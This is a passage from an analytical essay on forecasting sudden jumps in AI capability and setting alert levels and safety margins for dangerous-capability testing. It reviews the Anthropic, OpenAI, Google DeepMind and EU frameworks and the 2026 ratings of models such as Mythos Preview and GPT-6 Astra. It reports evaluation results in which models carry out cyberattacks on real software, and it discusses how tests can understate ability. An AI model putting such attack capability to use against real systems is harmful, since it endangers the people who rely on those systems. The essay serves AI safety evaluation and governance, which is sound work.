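The most direct evidence for the probability of a jump is the set of past residuals, the distances between earlier models and the trend line drawn before each appeared. But a dozen releases are too few to estimate that probability precisely. If one of 12 contained a jump, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.2% to 38%. Across that range, the mixture gives a 0.3% to 24% chance that the next model will land more than 6 months ahead of the trend.

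A record with no jumps is also weak evidence that jumps are rare. If the true rate were 10%, a forecaster would still see no jumps in 12 releases 28% of the time. Even ten jumps in 100 releases would give a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 18% for the rate, and AI developers would probably have changed their methods several times by the time 100 record-setting models had come out.

Expert judgement can supplement the release data. Suppose an expert starts with a jump rate of 10% and gives that opinion the same weight as data from ten releases, one of which had a jump. After 12 real releases, the estimate becomes 4.5% if none had a jump, 9% if one did, and 14% if two did. This is also shrinkage, but of the jump rate rather than the capability score. The estimate is an average over possible jump rates, and it is enough for forecasting the next release alone because the chance of a large lead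 increases linearly with the jump rate.

The opinion may rest on little analysis. *A prior for technological discontinuities* raises the chance of a large, robust discontinuity from about 10% for a typical technology to 30% for AI, and describes the adjustment as unprincipled. Christiano and Yudkowsky also spent little time on their olympiad forecasts.

A forecaster can raise the jump rate when there are signs of change, such as a new training method. Google trained its olympiad model with new reinforcement learning techniques, and OpenAI also credited new methods. Suppose a new training method precedes 60% of jumps but only 20% of ordinary releases. A forecaster who starts with a jump rate of 10% should then use 25% when a release has a new method and 5% when it doesn't. The chance of a lead above 6 months becomes 15% in the first case and 3% in the second. These percentages are invented,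 and nobody has a long enough record to estimate them well. Such signs can also mislead, as when the large expansion of reinforcement learning before GPT-5 led some people to expect a jump that didn't come.

A narrower trend can also give warning of a jump. Until 1957, planes were the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic. Grace argues that someone tracking rocket speeds could have foreseen the jump, because they were rising faster than plane speeds and a rocket can't cover that distance without reaching a very high speed. In AI, the equivalent would be a method that still fails at the whole task but is improving faster than the methods that hold the record.

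Spending is another possible sign of a jump. A reply to *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates that a secret US project costing $1 trillion, when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million, would put AI just under four years ahead of the trend in computing power. That lead is too small to count as a discontinuity in AI Impacts' survey, but it would be an enormous jump to make in months.

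### Expecting too many jumps

A forecaster who has missed one jump may start to predict them too often. The simplest version of this mistake is to add the full 7 months to every point forecast. If only one release in ten has a jump, this raises the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from 3.1 months to 7.0.

False alarms also become more likely as the number of tests grows. Suppose a forecaster follows 20 benchmarks and announces a jump whenever a model lands more than 4 months ahead on any of them. Ordinary error pushes a single result that high only 2.3% of the time. But if the errors are independent, 37% of models that made no jump will still score that high on at least one of the 20 benchmarks.

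Forecasters can also count the same jumps twice. A trend line fitted to years that contained jumps already includes their average contribution to progress, so adding 0.7 months for future jumps would make the mean too high. Forecasters can correct this by lowering the whole mixture by 0.7 months. The mean then stays on the trend line and an ordinary release lands slightly below it, but the chance of a lead above 6 months is still 5.4%.

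### When the curve might flatten

Some trends do end. According to AI Impacts, growth in the airspeed record accelerated in 1956 from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year. A forecaster who extended the faster pace from the last record, set in 1976, would now expect a record above 8,000 miles per hour, but it is still about 2,200. Shipbuilders took about forty years to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

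In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that AI might be approaching such a limit. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. They dated its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, to 6 June 2025. The sigmoid had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

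The comparison favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising this same error. METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. On the raw scale, errors on the newest models count far more. Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4 a horizon of 4 minutes. Missing that by 25% adds 1 to the total squared error, while missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 25% adds about 1,170. The sigmoid also has an extra adjustable number, and Ge and colleagues tested both curves only on the data used to fit them. They acknowledge these problems.

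Later models soon exceeded the curve. A sigmoid of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out only two months after that point, so the ceiling was probably no more than about twice GPT-5's horizon, or under five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which capability is the product of two sigmoids, one for the basic language model and one for the reasoning that developers added in 2024. Each levels off, but their product can keep growing quickly as long as a new component takes over when an old one slows down. On this view, extending the exponential assumes that the next breakthrough will arrive in time. Their fit stayed close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then flattened. METR's November results, on its new tasks, show no such slowdown.

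*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, lists the paper first among predictions that a trend would flatten sooner than it did. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling. Official energy forecasters repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would stall, and it didn't. Alexander chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they show that the mistake is possible but not how common it is. Ge and colleagues said that they weren't offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. Their curve failed as a prediction, but their argument that past data alone can't rule out a plateau still holds.

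Alexander suggests applying Lindy's law to trends whose causes we don't understand. The law holds that a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. If the current era of AI progress began in 2019, it is seven years old, and the chance that it ends within two more years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. But Alexander also says that a trend's age should be measured from its last change of shape. If the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 counts as such a change, the trend is a little over two years old, and the chance of another change within two years is almost half. That change could be a slowdown or a further acceleration.

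A mixture can include a slowdown as well as a jump. Suppose one release in ten lands about 7 months behind the trend, with the same spread as for jumps, and eight in ten are ordinary. The mean returns exactly to the trend line, but the chance of landing more than 6 months ahead is still 6.2%, as is the chance of landing more than 6 months behind.

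## Setting an alert level below a danger threshold

A developer that starts building safeguards only when a model reaches the danger threshold will finish them too late, even if progress is steady. It needs an alert level, a lower test score that triggers action early enough to finish the safeguards in time. The gap between the alert level and the danger threshold is the safety margin, and a developer whose forecast allows for jumps will set a wider one.

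### The margin formula

Suppose a model scores just below the alert level, so nobody acts. Capability keeps rising until the next test, which sets off the alarm, and it rises further while the developer puts safeguards in place. A jump could arrive at any time in this period, and the tests may have understated the model's ability all along. The safety margin M has to cover all four:

M = gI + gS + gJ + U

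Here g is the expected progress in points a month, I is the number of months between tests, and S is the number of months that safeguards take. J is the allowance for a jump, in months of progress, and U is the allowance for understated ability, in points. If T is the danger threshold, the alert level A is

A = T − M

Suppose the danger threshold is 100 points and capability rises by 1.2 points a month. Tests are run every 3 months, and safeguards take another 3 months to put in place. If we leave U at zero for now, the trend alone requires a margin of 1.2 × (3 + 3), or 7.2 points, so the alert level is 92.8. Allowing for a jump of 7 months' progress, the estimated size of Mythos Preview's lead in hacking, adds 8.4 points to the margin and lowers the alert level to 84.4.

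This still leaves some risk. Under the earlier mixture forecast, with a jump in one release in ten, about one release in twenty lands more than 7 months ahead of trend. If one new model comes out at the end of the six months, it has up to a 5% chance of crossing the threshold before the safeguards are ready. The same margin also covers six months of progress at up to 2.6 points a month, so it would still be enough if the pace doubled, but not if it tripled.

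Crossing the threshold is most dangerous when people can use the model. In an example protocol for testing whether AI could cause serious harm on its own, METR (2024) separates the decisions to keep a model, use it inside the company, release it and build a stronger version. A developer that tests a finished model and postpones its release until safeguards are ready can prevent most misuse even if the alert comes late. But before release, staff may be using the model, and someone could steal it.

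### What more frequent testing buys

Testing every month instead of every three months raises the alert level in our example from 84.4 to 86.8, and weekly testing raises it to 87.7. Even constant testing couldn't raise it above 88.0, because the wait between tests accounts for only 3.6 points of the 15.6-point margin.

Developers still need to allow for a jump even if they test frequently, because when the whole jump arrives in one training run, there is no intermediate model to test. For example, suppose neither of two developers allows for jumps. One tests every three months and sets its alert level at 92.8. The other tests weekly and, needing less margin, sets its level at 96.1. If a jump of 8.4 points arrives just after each has tested a model slightly below its alert level, both will measure about 104.8 at their next test. Both models will then be well past the threshold, and safeguards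 will take another three months.

The weekly tester finds out sooner, so its model is above the threshold without safeguards for a little over three months, compared with six for the other developer. That could prevent a lot of harm, but neither developer gets any warning.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for basing how often it tests on whether it notices jumps, because a jump may already be too large for the available safeguards by the time the developer notices it. It recommends testing on a frequent, regular schedule instead. It also criticises the developer for relying on a "safety buffer" without describing it. Publishing the values of g, I, S, J and U would answer that criticism.

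Testing saved copies during a training run can give some warning if the ability grows gradually, but it works less well if the ability appears abruptly, as it did in the small models that Baherwani and colleagues studied. An unfinished model may also do badly on tests because it hasn't yet had the training that makes its abilities usable.

### How far tests understate ability

A test score depends on the model and how well the testers use it, so it can understate the model's ability. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* gives this risk as one reason for a safety buffer, along with the need for months of warning.

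METR (2024) measured the effect of post-training and better tools with 195 moderately easy tasks for AI agents. Agents built on the original pretrained GPT-4 completed 5% of them, and OpenAI's post-training raised that to 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools and added a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once someone has fine-tuned it well. But METR had only limited access to GPT-4, so a developer or a thief with the full model might have improved it more.

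*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed a wider range of techniques and converted each gain into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Most gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If training compute quadruples every year, a fivefold increase equals 14 months of growth and a twentyfold increase equals 26 months. U should include only the techniques that the testers left out and others might use.

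The largest recent evidence concerns how much computing a model may use during a test. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the leading models' time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. That is almost three doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month doubling time AISI had estimated earlier. In our example, 13 months corresponds to about 16 points, as much as the rest of the margin combined.

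A low limit can also make progress look slower than it is. AISI found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If the true pace in our example were 60% higher than g, it would be 1.9 points a month, and expected progress over the six months would be 11.5 points instead of 7.2.

More computing power helps more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the token limits that testers typically use with much higher ones. The higher limits added about 12 percentage points on both Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and a set of 12 FrontierMath problems. On a programming benchmark and a medical one, they added only 0.3 points.

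McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks where they tested this, by 6 to 17 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9 points when it wasn't. Hackers often get this kind of feedback because they can see whether an attack worked.

Reducing U by testing more thoroughly is therefore better than guessing a large value for it. METR recommends a computing budget of at least twice what a person would be paid to do the task. It also suggests asking whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the model's score. If the score is still rising at the largest budget the testers can afford, they should treat it as a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

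### Tests that give too little warning

Even a test that brings out everything a model can do makes a poor alarm if most scores are near 0% or 100%. Suppose a test has 100 questions and follows the ECI formula with a slope α of 1. The standard error of a model's estimated capability is 0.2 units when it scores 50%, but 0.7 units when it scores 2% or 98%. At those extremes, the testers would need almost 13 times as many questions to match the precision at 50%.

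METR advises testers who want 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold to repeat the tests until the whole confidence interval is below the threshold, or else to treat the model as above it. Getting the whole interval below the threshold may be impossible for models near the tests' ceiling. For example, the upper error bars on AISI's time horizon estimates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were very large.

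Repeated scores of zero don't show how close a model is to success. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a significant shift in tests by the company Irregular, on hard tasks where models had previously almost never succeeded. An alarm based only on tasks like these would not have gone off for most of the time that models were getting closer to success.

One remedy is to include tasks of graded difficulty. METR's example protocol sorts tasks into seven levels, from a few minutes of human work to more than a week, with each level about four times as long as the one before. The sum of the success rates at all levels, L, gives a time horizon of 4^L/60 hours. In one of its examples, the success rates from easiest to hardest are 100%, 94%, 80%, 50%, 10%, 0% and 0%, so L is 3.34 and the time horizon is 1.7 hours. In another, the model does much better on the middle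 levels and reaches 8.2 hours, but it still fails every task at the two hardest levels, so an alarm based only on those levels would not distinguish the two models.

Testers can also give partial credit within a task, as AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* does by counting the steps a model completes in a simulated attack. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, so it would have triggered an alert set at 15 steps two months before Mythos Preview completed the attack. It's easy to choose 15 in hindsight, but an alert based only on completed attacks would have given no warning.

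When a whole task is too dangerous or expensive to test, testers can measure the skills it requires. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls these tests bottleneck assessments and relies on experts to choose the skills. If an attack needs five skills, the weakest one deserves the closest attention, because the attack isn't feasible until the model has all five. Skill tests can trigger an alert too early if they miss a skill. AI matched the best virologists on a written test, but it didn't help novices complete the tasks in the laboratory trial.

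Easy tests have a similar problem. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Longer studies could settle the question, but more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposes adding "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. One example tests whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Limit evals are too slow and costly to run regularly, but they can check whether an alarm from an easier test was justified.

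### When the probability is high enough to act

The margin formula doesn't determine how large a jump to allow for. Weather forecasters have a rule for a similar decision. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, consider someone who can pay a cost C for a precaution that prevents a loss L. Acting costs C whatever happens. Doing nothing costs p × L on average, where p is the probability of the event. The person should therefore act when

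p > C/L

If a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking whenever the probability of that loss is above 10%. Loss that would happen even with the precaution doesn't count, so if a precaution prevents only half the loss, the probability has to be twice as high to justify the same cost.

A forecast can have an accurate median and still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the latest model in our example scores 85.6, and its successor is due in just under six months. Safeguards will be ready in time if the developer starts now, but slightly too late if it waits for the next test. Starting now costs an extra $50 million and would avert a $1 billion loss if the successor crosses the threshold, so the cost-loss ratio is 5%.

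If the trend holds, the successor will score about 92.8, six months' progress below the threshold. A forecaster who assumes there will be no jump gives the successor a 0.13% chance of crossing the threshold and recommends waiting. One who expects one release in ten to jump gives it a 6.2% chance and recommends acting. Their median forecasts differ by only 0.3 points. If the second forecaster is right about jumps, waiting costs $62 million on average, $12 million more than acting now.

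Palmer and Richardson found a related problem in forecasts of European rainfall in the summer of 2014. A forecast of a single rainfall amount was no more useful than the long-run frequency of rain for people with very low or very high cost-loss ratios. A probability forecast was useful to a much wider range of people. Safeguards against catastrophic uses of AI are likely to have low cost-loss ratios because the possible losses are so large.

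Even this rule may be too relaxed for catastrophes, because it minimises the average loss. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) considers a month of daily warnings about a hazard that occurs on one day in 30, where the precaution costs a tenth of the loss. A forecaster who wants the lowest average loss should accept false alarms on 8% of the safe days, but one who wants to limit the worst monthly losses should accept them on 23%. By Stephenson's formula for the forecaster's skill, accepting the higher rate increases the share of hazards caught from just under half to about three-quarters.

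For AI, C and especially L are much harder to estimate than in weather forecasting. If the true loss in our example were $10 billion, the developer should act at a probability of 0.5%. If it were $100 million, the developer should wait until the probability reached 50%. People can't use the rule to settle a disagreement that large, but they can use it to tell whether they disagree about the forecast or about the harm.

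### The case against a wide margin

A wide margin means putting safeguards in place long before they are likely to be necessary. If progress stays on trend, models will reach the danger threshold 10 to 13 months after one triggers the alert at 84.4. Safeguards take three months to put in place, so they will be ready 7 to 10 months early. During that time they may block legitimate work by biologists and security researchers, and postponing a release also delays any benefits from the model.

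Most alarms will also seem unnecessary, because a developer that acts at a 5% probability should expect no crossing after 19 of every 20 such alarms. People may then stop responding. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) shows that if false alarms make people ignore warnings, forecasters can do better by warning only at a probability above the cost-loss ratio.

Evidence that false alarms make people less likely to follow warnings is mixed. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to salt roads against ice. For one group, 29 of the 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms, and for another, 38 of 56 were. The second group trusted the warnings less and was less likely to follow them, though the effect was moderate. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf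 Effect?*, found that among residents of the southeastern United States, neither the number of tornado warnings in a county nor the share that were false predicted whether people took protective action.

But those residents had little idea how often the warnings were false. An AI developer knows the history of its own alarms, so the salting experiment may be the better comparison. The developer also bears the burden of each precaution, which gives it another reason to dismiss the next alarm.

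An alert level can also be too low to be useful. If we raise the jump allowance to 12 months and add 16 points for understated ability, the alert level falls to 62.4, which is 31 months below the threshold at the trend's pace. Nearly every new model from a leading developer might exceed that level, so the alert would no longer help anyone decide which models need urgent attention.

A cautious alert level can quickly become outdated. In its 2024 protocol, METR suggested that a model with a time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, and called this bound "very conservative". Seventeen months later, GPT-5 had a horizon of more than two hours on METR's newer tasks. The bound therefore gave no reassurance about GPT-5, but exceeding it did not show that the model was dangerous.

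### Cheap precautions first

Some of these objections are weaker for AI than for the weather. When a storm misses a town, the preparations are mostly wasted. When an AI alarm sounds too soon, the safeguards are usually still useful, because later models will need them unless progress stalls, the safeguards become obsolete or the test was a poor guide to danger.

A developer can also narrow the margin by covering the combined error instead of adding up the worst case for each part. Suppose two independent errors each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. Adding their 95th percentiles gives a margin of 9.9 points. But both errors are rarely that large at once, so 7.0 points cover their total 95% of the time. Preparing safeguards in advance narrows the margin too. If S falls from three months to one, the alert level rises by 2.4 points without any extra risk.

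The best reply to the cost objection is to use several alert levels, with cheap precautions first and stronger ones later. Under the cost-loss rule, a cheap precaution is worth taking at a much lower probability of crossing the threshold than an expensive one. We apply this rule to our example in the table, choosing J so that the probability of crossing equals the cost-loss ratio. We assume each precaution takes three months, one new model arrives in the six-month period, and U is zero. The costs are invented.

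| Precaution | Cost as a share of the loss it averts | Allowance for a jump | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring of users | 1% | 11.6 months | 78.9 |
| Filters that block dangerous requests | 5% | 7.0 months | 84.4 |
| Much stronger security against theft | 20% | 2.3 months | 90.0 |

With these levels, a model that scores 80 triggers closer monitoring but no filters or expensive security programme. The next model could still jump past several levels at once, so the developer should prepare the stronger precautions in advance.

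Testing can follow the same pattern. METR's template policy for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable begins with low-cost tests and "pre-hazard thresholds", and leaves stronger measures for later. The 2024 protocol also recommends that developers often respond to a first alarm by pausing and building better tests, rather than paying for expensive safeguards against a risk that may not exist. This makes a low alert level much cheaper, but development has to stop during the pause. If it continues while staff build the new tests, S has to include that time.

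Replacing a test after a model has reached the alert level also creates an opportunity for abuse. METR warns that developers may face intense pressure to design new tests that give the result they want, and recommends scrutiny by independent experts and, where possible, the public. A developer can reduce this problem by choosing the follow-up test and its passing score before a model reaches the alert level.

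## What current safety frameworks require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, and the EU has a code of practice that covers many of the same topics. None of the four gives a number for the safety margin. They differ on what triggers a test and whether a developer must forecast the capabilities of its next models.

### The rules in late 2026

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out in April, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI was still using its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to rate new models in September 2026. Each company wrote its own policy and can change it.

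The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and the code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the four dangers that the code singles out: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. OpenAI (2026) says this document explains how the company meets legal requirements, and that the company still bases its own decisions on the Preparedness Framework.

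| Framework | What triggers a test | How often | Alert level or margin | Forecast of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk report falls due, or a model is much more capable than earlier ones | Reports every 3 to 6 months | No fixed margin | Can trigger the threshold for automated AI research |
| OpenAI | A deployment might reach a new danger threshold | No fixed interval | Test scores that suggest a model has reached the threshold, with no margin | Helps decide whether to test during development |
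| Google DeepMind | First outside release of a frontier model, or a large gain in a later version | No fixed interval | Alert thresholds and a "safety buffer" of unstated size | Not required |
| EU code | Trigger points that the developer chooses, and release | Updated reports at least every 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Margin required, but the developer sets its size | Required |

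Anthropic's framework sets deadlines for publishing analyses but not for testing models. Each risk report includes test results for the models it covers. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. If only staff use the model, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Staff may already have been using the model before that determination, so a jump in capability can go unreported for more than 30 days.

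OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, as well as any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff will use it. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score which suggests that a model may have reached the danger threshold. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the indicative threshold on a virology test is 31%, which about one expert in five would beat. An indicative threshold marks the danger threshold itself, so unlike an alert level, it leaves no room for progress before the next test. But OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards if a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

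Google DeepMind's framework has the closest equivalent to the alert level in the margin formula. Its alert thresholds are meant to show when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level and draws up a response. If progress becomes too fast for the buffer, the company may also test more often or move the alert thresholds. But it isn't required to do either, and it can't detect faster progress in advance if the whole gain arrives with one model.

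Version 3.1 also adds "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds for significant but less severe risks. They cover weapons, AI research and misalignment, but not hacking. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, counts these levels as an improvement but criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

Only the EU code requires a developer to forecast when its models will become more dangerous. The developer has to define risk tiers, including at least one that its models haven't reached, and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer has to explain its assumptions. When judging whether a risk is acceptable, the developer must add a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability and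 for tests that understate what a model can do. A developer could satisfy these rules with a forecast that assumes smooth progress, since the code doesn't require a separate probability of a jump.

### What replaced multiples of training compute

The first company frameworks tied tests to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for gains in efficiency. Anthropic carried out a full assessment after every fourfold increase, or after three months of post-training improvements, and aimed for a sixfold buffer below the danger threshold. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase so that it would have notice before a model reached a threshold.

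Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. At that pace, the fourfold increase between tests under its old rule would take 7.6 months, and the sixfold increase covered by the buffer would take 9.8. The buffer would therefore cover one full interval between tests and leave about two months for everything else in the margin formula, including safeguards and jumps.

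Unlike a calendar rule, a compute rule has the advantage of adjusting to the pace of progress. If the pace doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year, and the fourfold increase would take only 3.8 months. Under a calendar rule, two risk reports published six months apart would then have a year of progress at the normal pace between them.

A compute rule can miss capability gains that need little extra compute. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, and that it was releasing better models more often than ever. It therefore decided to rely more on automated tests that it could run for each deployment, and to check them with occasional deeper studies.

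Anthropic loosened its rules in October 2024. It lengthened the post-training interval from three months to six because, it said, testing every three months had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would improve its models, explaining that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence.

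That is a good reason not to treat six as exact. But a developer that is less certain about its next model needs a wider margin, and an informal estimate makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the margin has widened. Anthropic could have kept a rough number and published the uncertainty around it.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. Anthropic relied heavily on rule-out tests to show this. These tests are much easier than the dangerous task, so a model that fails them almost certainly can't do the task itself. Once models start passing the tests, the company needs another way to show that they are far enough from the thresholds.

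By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had saturated the tests used to rule out that a model had reached the threshold for automated AI research, so Anthropic relied on its staff's judgement to decide that the model was below it. The company was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

One way for a model to meet the threshold is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" the doubled pace of AI progress described earlier. Anthropic measures the previous pace over at least three generations of models, and the new pace must also be twice what Anthropic would have expected without AI's help. Further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

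The slope ratios in April varied too much to show whether the pace of progress had doubled, and Anthropic attributed the gains to human researchers. In June, its system card described progress as on trend, which matched public models' scores on Epoch AI's index.

Anthropic revised the wording of the threshold in April and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July version specifies that a steady overall pace of progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that the existing trend may continue if gains from AI are only making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

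Under this reading, Anthropic could miss an approaching jump. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research while a shortage of computer chips halves it. The overall pace stays the same, so Anthropic observes no acceleration. When the shortage ends, the pace doubles, although the AI tools haven't improved. To catch this in advance, Anthropic would have to apply the "or expect" part of its rule and forecast the end of the shortage.

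METR said in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The doubled pace mentioned earlier, with its range of 1.3 to 3 times, comes from METR's own assessment, published on 5 November, and is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff, which is much more than an outside forecaster could see. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could be read as showing one step up at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. The internal models don't fit that pattern. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

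The public can't check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That risk is real, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement about a number close to the threshold. If the uncertainty is lognormal and the range is symmetrical, there is about a 50% chance that the true speed-up is at least 2. Cotra, who works at METR, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

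Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended securities filing on 10 November. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

By Anthropic's account, the rule worked in advance. But by METR's central estimate, the faster pace had already lasted about a year before the declaration and produced about 12 months of extra progress. METR's range for that extra progress runs from less than 4 months to about 24. Nobody could have confirmed a lasting change of pace in the first few weeks, but Anthropic could have used the "or expect" part of its rule earlier.

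Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to security research, to logging all critical AI development work and checking the logs for problems, and to more thorough tests of its safeguards and its models' behaviour, but doesn't oblige it to stop development. Stronger measures, such as showing that even a government-backed attacker couldn't misuse or steal a model to cause a catastrophe, are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace.

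Anthropic's policy commits it to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a model that meets the threshold, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. In both cases, Anthropic first has to judge what its competitors are doing, which is difficult when they also keep their best models private.

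### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI's framework has two main danger thresholds in each field, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release, while a Critical model also needs much stronger safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a goal.

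OpenAI prepared for High cybersecurity risk before it rated a model at that level. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that scores on a hacking test rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. By December, OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High. The test was useful as a warning because its scores still had room to rise.

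OpenAI based the Critical rating on tests of a model that already existed, but it gave the rating before releasing the model to the public. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says that after a few days of tests on Astra, the company couldn't rule out Critical capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the company released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

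The system card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code (SRE-Bench, best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Attacks on software like OpenAI's internal systems (Sandbox Bench) | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Attacks on real software and hardware (FrontierCyber) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
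| Long attack scenarios (CyScenarioBench, average success) | 27% | 59% |

These are large gains for one release, but OpenAI doesn't compare them with a trend fitted beforehand, so they don't show how many months ahead of trend Astra was. Automated tests also gave limited warning. OpenAI retired the two it had used to assess High because models had saturated them. Astra then scored 100% on another test, ExploitBench, perhaps partly because it had learned about the flaws during training. In one task it failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one and used that.

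OpenAI therefore also relied on supervised attacks on real products. Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser, but experts found that the version it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account. The experts weren't allowed to give it ideas.

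The evidence for the rating is mixed. Irregular, the outside company that ran FrontierCyber, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. If "many" well-protected systems means more than a browser and an operating system, Astra might not have met the definition. AISI's network tests supported the rating in December, three months after release. OpenAI was right not to wait for them, because an unnecessary safeguard usually does less harm than a missing one.

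In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its safety framework before any of its models reached Critical. It still hadn't done so when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), 11 days after the first warning about Astra. Most of the framework dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

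The current version of OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI instead announced stricter controls and paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. Whether this followed the rule depends on whether those controls met a Critical standard, which the framework had never defined.

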